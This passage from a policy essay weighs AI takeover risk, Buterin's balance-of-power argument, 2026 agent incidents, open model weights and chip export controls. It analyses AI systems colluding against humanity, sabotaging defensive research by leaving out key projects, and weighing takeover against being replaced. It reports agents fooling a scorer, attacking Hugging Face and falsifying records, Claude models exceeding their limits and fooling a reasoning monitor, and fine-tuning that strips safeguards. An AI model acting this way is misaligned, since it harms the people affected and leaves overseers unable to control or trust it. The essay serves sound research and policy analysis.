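The AI Futures Project also doubts that companies will demand proof of reliability first. In July 2025 the social media site X updated its chatbot Grok, apparently without adequate testing, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This was far from a catastrophe, but the company had skipped the gradual testing that Narayanan and Kapoor count on.

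The critics also reject the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor class misalignment as speculative and contrast it with nuclear war, yet two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. In early March 2020, some observers similarly thought that a global Covid pandemic depended on too many unproven assumptions to worry about. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks, and they want more research on them, so the critics are partly objecting to a conclusion that the two did not draw.

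A more damaging objection to a strategy built on defensive AI is that the defender has no protection if its own system and the attacker's are both misaligned. In the worst branch of *AI 2027*, the United States and China use AI systems to defend against each other, and the two systems make a deal between themselves.

Toner limits her adaptation strategy to misuse by people and is "much less sanguine" that it would help against AI takeover. To address takeover, she is more open to measures aimed at the few developers of the most advanced systems, including hardware that could help verify a US-China agreement.

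Some resilience plans do try to cover this threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Mazarr counts AI systems that escape control among the dangers a country should prepare to absorb. But his version of resilience includes alignment and control research, and he would pair resilience with enough investment in AI to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, but accepts that a single sharp threshold could change the situation.

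### Buterin's argument for a balance of power

Buterin offers the most developed argument that resilience could work against a hostile superintelligence. He considers the branch of *AI 2027* in which a system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He personally expects a slower timeline, but accepts the fast one for the sake of argument and disputes the ending. His reasoning has four steps:

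1. The scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.
2. If other people had AI nearly as good as the leader's, they could use it to clean the air, detect new viruses and repair software. Defence is therefore unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else comes close to keeping up.
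3. The defenders do not have to be sure of winning. An AI that already has a powerful position would be taking a risk by attacking, and a high chance of even partial failure might deter it.
4. Spreading AI capabilities widely therefore adds safety. A single dominant developer reduces it, because people would have no countermeasures if that developer's AI turned out to be misaligned.

Deterrence works best against an AI system that has a lot to lose and no prospect of better odds later. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and not attacking at *s*. Attacking is better on average only if the chance of success is greater than *s*. If *s* is 0.7, defences that cut the chance of success from 95 to 60 percent will deter an attack, even though it would probably still succeed. But if the AI expects its developer to replace it soon, *s* might be only 0.1, and the same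 defences would not deter it. If its chances were improving, the AI might also prefer to wait and attack later.

Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack everyone's defences and disable them at once. Finally, it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

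He thinks the first precondition may or may not be met. Governments might all depend on one supplier, or they might choose a mixture of locally developed and open-source technology. The second precondition rests on his optimism about using AI to test new software, but people would also have to finish repairing old software before the attack.

To meet the third precondition, he would give people AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. A brilliant persuader would then face a person assisted by a slightly less brilliant analyst. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very difficult, but suggests it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

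Buterin opposes speeding up AI and supports slowing superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He also wants alignment research and transparency rules. He calls his arguments speculative and says nobody should act as if they were nearly certain.

### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, answered Buterin point by point on the forum LessWrong, and other researchers joined in. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that hostility to open-source AI was becoming riskier, and he also did not want a single dominant AI to be the only plan.

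The researcher Abram Demski objected that Buterin's defences would come from AI. If the best systems were all misaligned and allied, they could fail to produce any technology that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo made the same point about personal AI assistants. In the worst branch, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that this kind of sabotage could expose the AI. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts included, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could train against it.

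Kokotajlo doubted that an omission would look suspicious. He argued that experts today could list ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and nobody would treat its failure to adopt them as proof of bad intentions. An AI could likewise work on many visible defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. He accepted that this would change if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expected the leadership to trust it. Davidson's check therefore depends on people being suspicious before they have much evidence.

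### Would rival systems cooperate or compete?

Buterin's argument depends on powerful AI systems holding one another back. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought that if there were several superintelligences and none were aligned, they would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains.

One commenter replied that a misaligned system might do better by siding with people. Three systems that took over together might each get a third of the world's resources, but humanity could offer one of them 80 percent for its help against the other two. The researcher Thane Ruthenis argued that people could not enforce such a bargain, so the system could betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden agreed that cooperation between the systems was not certain, though he doubted that humanity would make a credible offer of that size.

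The outcome would be different if at least one of the systems was aligned and close to the front. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But he expected that aligning a system would set a company back by more than three months, and that companies in a race would not accept the delay. Davidson thought a six-month gap might not matter much, because an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. He saw this as a reason not to merge all the developers into one project.

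A lead of a few months gives a developer a larger capability advantage when progress is faster. Mozilla measured that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, a developer three months ahead has a system that handles tasks about 1.5 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, that developer's system would handle tasks eight times as long. Open models' current lag of about three months might matter far more in a takeoff.

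### How competition changes the odds

Competition means more attempts at building an aligned system, but each attempt may be less careful. To use invented numbers, a single developer might have a 30 percent chance of producing an aligned superintelligence, while five developers racing each other might each have a 10 percent chance. The five might succeed or fail independently, or they might all make the same mistake because they train their systems in similar ways.

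| Developers | At least one system is aligned | The most capable system is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Five, independent, no loss of care | 83% | 30% |
| Five, independent, racing | 41% | 10% |
| Five, all alike, no loss of care | 30% | 30% |
| Five, all alike, racing | 10% | 10% |

If Buterin is right, the first column of percentages is the important one, because one aligned system near the frontier could help everyone else defend themselves. Five independent developers would then be better than one unless racing made them so much less careful that each one's chance of building an aligned system fell below about 7 percent.

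The last column fits Kokotajlo's view that the world might cope with misalignment in weaker systems but not in the most powerful ones. In that case, competition never helps, and it does harm when developers race. The last column may even be too optimistic, since the least careful developer is probably more likely than the others to take the lead.

Demski argued that even thousands of AI developers might not be independent of one another, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. If so, a government would gain little by adding more such companies and would do better to fund different approaches to alignment.

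The dispute therefore depends on how far ahead the leader gets, how much safety work developers give up to keep pace, whether their systems fail in the same way, and whether misaligned systems would cooperate. It also depends on whether an aligned AI a few months behind could protect people against the leader. Researchers can study most of these questions before anyone builds a superintelligence.

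### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found ways to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of these were trying to find out how a program would score them, so they could fool it.

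Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, even when they gained nothing. This makes cooperation between AI systems more plausible. However, the agents ran on models from a single company, so the attack is little evidence of whether rival companies' systems would work together. Their goal was also narrow. According to Cotra, they were trying to score well and did not try very hard to hide from people, although some falsified records that a person might have read.

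Cotra personally thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She forecasts that within another six months agents could probably keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, though this is not a finding of the investigation. She is only mildly reassured that the agents did not seriously hide their actions this time, because future agents may cover their tracks better.

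Others saw an ordinary engineering failure. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that basic precautions would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses "normal accident", a sociologist's term for the failures that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to produce.

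If Khlaaf is right, the incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that ordinary controls can work but weakens their expectation that companies will use them. OpenAI had strong reason to isolate agents it was testing for their ability to hack, and it failed to do so.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside computer systems without permission during security tests. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the targets were real. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The models' behaviour looks more like bad judgement than the pursuit of their own goals, but bad judgement in a much more capable system could still be very dangerous.

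The assessment gives mixed evidence on layered safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. A safeguard that relies on a system's own explanation can fail along with the system. Anthropic's checks before release also failed to reveal how serious the problem was.

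Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions and, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the practical effects were minimal. These cases show that an agent doing ordinary work can overstep its limits, but they are weak evidence of power-seeking.

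Anthropic has also collected case studies of models acting against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. These show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in normal use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low".

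The Hugging Face attack also partly supports Buterin's belief in wide access. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading OpenAI or Anthropic models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. If there had been only one developer, Hugging Face might have had no model to use. But OpenAI and Anthropic could also have helped by giving a known victim special access to their closed models, so the case does not show that everyone should have the same tools.

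These incidents show that agents can cooperate without permission and that companies can neglect simple precautions. None involved a superintelligence or showed a system with a lasting plan to take over. The cause is still unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR, the evaluation group where two of the investigators work, wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If a training method that every company uses caused the behaviour, competing systems are likely to share the fault, so having more of them would add little protection.

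### Competition and multiple regulators in the fast case

Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to stop companies from racing at the expense of safety, as it did in meatpacking and aviation. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But a car crash happens in public and is fairly easy to trace to the company. A developer that cuts safety work on a system it uses only internally may face no such penalty before the harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, whereas Buterin considers military-related projects the main source of risk.

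Fewer developers might make restraint easier. In AI Frontiers' *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner describes the argument that if developers were close to AGI and had not yet solved alignment, a small group would find it easier to coordinate and governments would find it easier to oversee them. But a small group would also bring the concentrated power and shared weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. Kokotajlo would rather govern AGI development through international coordination, which could restrain several developers without putting one company in charge.

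Competition between leading developers could therefore help or harm in the fast case. It helps if their systems fail independently and an aligned one stays at or near the frontier, but it does harm if racing makes every developer careless in the same way. The 2026 incidents give some reason to worry about carelessness but do not settle the question. Governments can still give trusted defenders better access without encouraging more companies to race. They should also be slow to merge developers into one, because a new competitor might take years to catch up if the merger proved a mistake.

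The value of having several regulators depends on their powers. Suppose three regulators each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a dangerous system. If any one of them can stop it, the chance of stopping it is 87.5 percent. If the developer needs approval from only one and can choose which, the chance is at most 50 percent, and probably lower because the developer will choose the most lenient. Several regulators with separate powers to stop a system would probably help in the fast case, though they would also raise more false alarms. Regulators that compete for companies' business would probably do harm.

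## Open model weights and exported chips: steps that cannot be taken back

A regulator that wrongly approves a closed model can still reverse the decision, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. After a developer publishes the weights, neither the developer nor any government can switch off every copy. Exported chips are a milder case because, although a government cannot easily get them back, it can count them, and they become less useful as they age.

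### What happens after publication

A model's weights are files of numbers that anyone who has them can copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over 3 million times a month. If it had had the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering the files, but every existing copy would have kept working.

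Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models. A company that runs a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate filters, but someone running an open model can leave the filters out. Refusals trained into the weights are only a little more durable, because a user can undo them by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, so a leading publisher of open weights accepts this point.

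Only one skilled team has to do the work, because it can then upload the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also note that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer can release a safer version later, but an attacker has no reason to install it.

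A policy of permitting releases is easier to reverse than a single release, because a government that allows open weights this year can forbid them for next year's models. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to stay ready to change course on openness makes sense for the policy, but it cannot help with a model that is already public.

Even a policy of allowing open weights is harder to reverse than it looks, because a later ban would leave people with the models they already have. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to carry out tasks. This training more than doubled its scores on tests of building working attacks. Anyone with the earlier weights, enough computing power and a good team could have attempted something similar. Publishing a model's weights therefore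 gives others some of the capability that later training can add.

Changing the rule also takes time. If a government needed a year to pass a ban, and AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks held, the last models released before the ban took effect could handle cyber tasks nearly six times as long as those the models that prompted it could handle.

### Why people want models nobody can switch off

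An incident in June 2026 illustrates the appeal of openness. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The department had removed the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

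The episode supports both sides. The government could reverse its decision within weeks, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published. But a hospital that depended on one of those models would have lost it overnight, whereas an open model running on the hospital's own computers would have kept working.

Tse and colleagues list further benefits of open weights. Defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems and keep sensitive data in-house while using it, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights. Small firms can build on a capable model without paying to train one, and speakers of less common languages can adapt it when a large company sees no profit in doing so. Wider ownership also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to control AI, which is the core of Buterin's case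 for a balance of power.

Openness only partly removes single points of failure. It protects better against a supplier that disappears than against a flaw copied into many models. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's open Qwen family. A flaw in the original can survive in many of them, and nobody can make their owners install a fix. A closed model may expose just as many customers to a flaw, but its developer can fix it for all of them at once.

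Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a precedent in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. This history is good evidence that software is hard to contain and that officials can misjudge what they are containing. It is weaker evidence about harm, because encryption mostly protects its user, while a model that can attack a power grid is useful to a defender only if the defender acts before the attacker.

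In the fast case, the risks of openness grow for reasons that Kapoor and Narayanan's examples don't cover. Each new open model would be closer to being able to do AI research or act unsupervised for long periods, and defenders would have less time before the next one. An open model that turned out to be misaligned also could not be corrected. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That fairly describes the record so far, but it is a poor basis for releasing a system that can run and improve itself, because the first strong evidence might come from a copy that nobody could stop.

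### How much risk one release adds

A release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. A new open model adds almost no risk if an equally capable one is already available, but it may add a lot if it is more capable than any other model.

The exposure formula from the race between attackers and defenders makes this more exact. Suppose the defence against some capability will be ready in *T* months, and another developer will publish an equally capable open model in *R* months. A release today causes *T* months of exposure. Without today's release, exposure would last *T* − *R* months, or zero if the defence came first. The release therefore adds *T* or *R* months of exposure, whichever is smaller. The table assumes that the defence needs nine more months (*T* = 9).

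| Months until a rival open model arrives | Months of exposure the release adds | Months by which its benefits arrive earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 24 | 9 | 24 |

The last column is easy to forget. A release that adds little risk because rivals are about to match it also adds little benefit, for the same reason. As long as the rival will arrive before the defence, the size of the lead makes no difference to whether the release is worthwhile. What counts is whether a month of open access does more good than harm. A long lead favours release only when a defence is coming soon, because the harm then stops growing while the benefits continue. (The model ignores the possibility that a release helps rivals catch up sooner.)

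How much an open model adds also depends on which models it is compared with. Z.ai's figures, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), put GLM-5.3 at 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, just ahead of the closed models Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It was still behind both at turning flaws into attacks. Compared with those models, it seems to add little. But on ExploitBench, which tests attacks, it scored 54.4 against 24.4 for GLM-5.2, so attackers who relied on Z.ai's open models gained a lot.

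Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models that are well behind the best closed ones. That could be too lenient, since closed developers can monitor their users and ban them. An open model six months behind the best closed one may still be the best a criminal can use without being watched. The right baseline for comparison is what attackers can already use freely, which for most of them means other open models, stolen accounts and ordinary hacking tools.

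Marginal risk can also mislead when several developers apply it at once. Suppose six companies could each publish similar weights this month, and that if none did, no such weights would appear for another year. Each company can truthfully say that its own release changes nothing, because the other five will publish anyway. Together they bring the capability forward by a year. Tse and colleagues recognise the related problem that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up even when each looks acceptable. A developer judging only its own release will miss this, so somebody has to assess the combined effect of all the releases.

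### What can one country's ban achieve?

Luong reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. According to Raschka's December figures, the best American open model was about 12 weeks behind the best Chinese one. If the United States banned open releases, an attacker could still use the better Chinese model. The ban would reduce misuse only if an American company would otherwise have released a model better than every open Chinese one. American researchers and small firms would lose domestic models and depend more on Chinese ones. Forbidding them to use Chinese models too would mainly restrict people who obey the law.

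The White House, by contrast, plans to exempt open models from its AI testing (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). An order that President Trump signed in June lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). In August the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary testing of closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Open models might face testing later if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the government had still not published it.

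The government checks models that a company could still withdraw but exempts open models, which it could not, and this is the opposite of what irreversibility alone would suggest. The exemption does little harm while American open models lag behind Chinese ones, because their marginal risk is low. It would become dangerous as soon as an American developer published a model that led the field, and changing the rules then would be too late for that model.

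The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, a recall would remove the official download but leave every other copy in use, so the Act's protection depends almost entirely on the duties that apply before release.

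China may soon have more influence over open weights than either. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it over the internet would not. The commerce ministry said that open-source publication would get automatic permission almost at once, and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain (Xie and Huang, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). But the proposal would also prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can help with both, so it is unclear which rule would apply to its successor.

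In July, Chinese officials discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. If Beijing did this, open models would fall further behind the frontier even without a new US law. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments to hold back a specific dangerous capability would achieve more than a ban by either one, and both now have a motive, since neither wants criminals to be able to automate cyberattacks.

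### Safeguards that might survive

A safeguard that still worked after a model's weights were published would reduce the need for any of this. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Methods applied after training have done badly. "Unlearning" is meant to make a trained model forget such material, but Tse and colleagues cite cases where fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that the best such methods withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests.

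*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards before training. The resulting model was over ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models protected only after training. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

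Two recent studies extend the idea. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out and also trained the model during pretraining to be worse at predicting it. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the model's performance as after filtering alone. The model had 1 billion parameters, about 1/300 the size of GLM-5.3. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested AI models of proteins instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling those proteins but not others, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. This is encouraging for biology, where a specialised model may be more dangerous than a chatbot.

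The durability of filtering is now disputed, however. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced a filtered model's apparent resistance to relearning in an unfiltered model that had learned from the harmful text. It did this by changing the unfiltered model's parameterisation, roughly the way its numbers represent the same calculation. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks harmful knowledge, and an attacker might find a way to speed it up. The paper concludes that filtering may provide little or no resistance once parameterisation is taken into account.

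A filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if someone gives it the relevant textbook, and Casper and colleagues know of no defence against this that fine-tuning cannot undo. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss appears to have been ineffective. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it.

Perhaps the biggest weakness of filtering is how little it costs to defeat. Casper and colleagues warn that even an attack requiring thousands of training steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. At 20 times that price, an attack would still cost hundreds of dollars or perhaps a few thousand. This might deter a curious teenager, but it would not stop an organised group that then shared the result. Obtaining suitable training data may be a greater obstacle, though nobody has measured how great. For now, filtering is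 worth doing as one layer of protection, particularly in biology, but it is not strong enough to justify a release that would otherwise be too dangerous.

Before release, a developer therefore needs to test what an expert could do with the weights after removing the safeguards and training the model for a harmful purpose. Ordinary tests of the finished product give only a lower limit on what such an expert could do. When Casper and colleagues surveyed leading open models, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported testing it with this kind of hostile fine-tuning before release. These tests would cost little compared with training the model, and a government could start by requiring them of the few developers near the frontier.

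### Delay, trusted access and prohibition

Developers and governments have more choices than publishing and not publishing.

| Choice | Benefit | Enforceability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | Highest for researchers, small firms and independent defenders, with the same access for attackers | Needs no enforcement | None for that model |
| Delayed release | The same benefits later, with a head start for defenders who get early access | Good for large domestic developers, but pointless if a rival publishes first | Full until the release, then none |
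| Trusted access for defenders | High for approved users, low for everyone else | Good while the model stays on the developer's servers | High, because the developer can close accounts |
| Prohibition | Gains time, but nobody outside the developer can use the model | Good against large domestic companies, poor abroad | High, because the developer can publish later, though the lost time is gone |

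On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, Axios reported that day. Selected security partners examined the model before the weights came out on 28 August. Two weeks is far less than most defenders need. The delay also didn't produce durable safeguards, since Anthropic later got past them in most of its test attempts. But Z.ai showed that a commercial developer can voluntarily delay a release without obvious damage to its business.

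*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. The registration requirement can stay in place as long as the danger lasts, but somebody has to choose who counts as a defender. In July 2026, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the US government began making that choice itself, although a White House official denied that it approves private releases. A foreign hospital or a journalist who criticises the government might reasonably doubt that Washington would give them access. Letting several independent bodies grant access would reduce this problem.

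Trusted access is reversible only if the users never receive the weights. A developer that lets a hundred approved organisations download them relies on the least secure of those organisations to protect them. Casper and colleagues discuss technical compromises, such as keeping some layers of the model on the developer's server, tying a model to particular hardware, or encrypting it so that it runs without revealing its weights. None is ready for this purpose. The encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion.

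For present cyber capabilities, it is probably best to give trusted defenders access first and release the model openly later. This gives defenders time to act before attackers do, and everyone else eventually gets the wider benefits. The delay should end once the main defences are in place or a rival publishes an equivalent model, because waiting longer would then protect nobody. Prohibition makes sense only if a capability is too dangerous ever to release and the countries with leading developers cooperate.

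### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. This is largely true of copying an existing capability, since a criminal needs only a few chips to run a downloaded model. It is less true of training the best models or running a million copies at once, because both need huge numbers of advanced chips, which a handful of companies design and make. In the fast case, the number of chips a country has could determine how much AI labour it can use.

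Chips are easier to track than model weights. A smuggler can copy weights in hours for almost nothing, but a chip diverted to one buyer is unavailable to others. Large clusters need buildings and power stations that satellites can see. Chips also fail, need support and fall behind newer ones. A government could have chips report their location, or have suppliers rent out time on them instead of selling them. Renting gives foreign companies computing power that the supplier can cut off, much as an online service lets them use a model without receiving its weights.

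US export policy can change quickly. In October 2022, the United States imposed its first broad controls, covering the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. A January 2025 framework extended controls to more countries, some model weights and large computing centres, according to DW. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, before companies had to comply. The administration also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, then allowed them again within months.

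In January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed companies to apply to export the H200, which has between six and seven times the H20's processing power, to China. Officials would review applications case by case, and a seller could ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it sold to US customers. More advanced chips stayed under tighter control. Each of these reversals applied to future shipments and did not affect the chips already in China.

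Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, roughly 13 percent of its revenue. According to press reports at the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered over 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, far more than it had in stock. But orders are a poor guide to deliveries, because Chinese officials have sometimes discouraged companies from buying chips that the US government allowed.

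Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024. Either the authorities catch only a small share of smuggled chips or the estimate is too high. But 2 million legal H200s would be about 14 times the middle estimate, so licence terms may matter more than better policing.

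Opponents of the controls say they cost American companies revenue and push China to build its own chip industry, which no later US government could undo. There is some support for this. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in Asia Society Policy Institute's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describes the shortage of computing power in China as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but adds that laboratories have to spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. AsiaOne's October report credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, while noting that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. Both accounts suggest the controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them, but nobody has a reliable figure for the delay.

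Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a "modest intervention" but doubt that they keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since open models are only months behind. Even a short delay has some value, though. Chinese laboratories publish most of their models, so anything that slows them also delays the date when criminals everywhere get the same capabilities. If the controls add three months to the lag, they remove up to three months of exposure. But they may also make it harder to agree on a joint limit on dangerous open weights, which would require China's cooperation, because Graylin names export controls as a main Chinese grievance.

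If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a chip sale is nearly as final as a release of model weights, because the chips will still be valuable when the exporting government most wants them back. Suppose that a chip loses half its value, relative to the newest ones, every two years. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, a chip exported two years earlier will still have half its relative value. After ten years it would have only about 3 percent, so a mistaken sale hardly matters if transformative AI is decades away.

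Chips cannot be taken back once sold, which is a reason to rent them out before selling any, and to sell in small batches with a review before each. A government that refuses to sell can usually reconsider the next year, having lost some revenue, although the refusal may have strengthened a foreign chip industry in the meantime. If it sells two years' supply at once, later reviews can change little.

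### Where openness becomes an irreversible mistake

Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who wants to restrict AI companies to specify the limits in advance, because they fear the demands will keep growing. For open weights, the limit depends on what the model can do and how far behind the frontier it is. The limit should apply to the model as it performs after an expert has removed its safeguards and trained it further, and only if nothing equivalent is already public.

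The capability threshold is the point at which misuse could do damage that society cannot recover from. Current cyber capability seems to be below it. Attacks using a model like GLM-5.3 could be very expensive for the victims, but companies can restore systems from backups, and fixes accumulate. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus would be above the threshold. So would a model that could do most of the research for its own successor and keep itself running against its owner's wishes.

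The necessary lag between closed and open release is the time that defences still need after the capability first appears in a closed model. If a defence takes 18 months to build and there are 3 months of warning, the necessary lag is 15 months. Leading open models now trail closed ones by roughly two to six months. For recoverable harms, such as most cyberattacks, the risk from this shortfall can be weighed against the benefits of open release. Releasing a pandemic-capable model too early would be a mistake that nobody could correct, since vaccine factories and clean air in public buildings take years. Under present conditions, a developer should not publish the first such model, and a government should forbid its publication. No lag is long enough for a model that could improve itself and resist control, because no known defence against it has a completion date.

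These thresholds can change. Tse and colleagues include a society's resilience in their test, so the same model might be too dangerous to publish in 2027 but acceptable in 2032, once screening, filters and vaccines are in place. Resilience measures therefore also allow more openness later.

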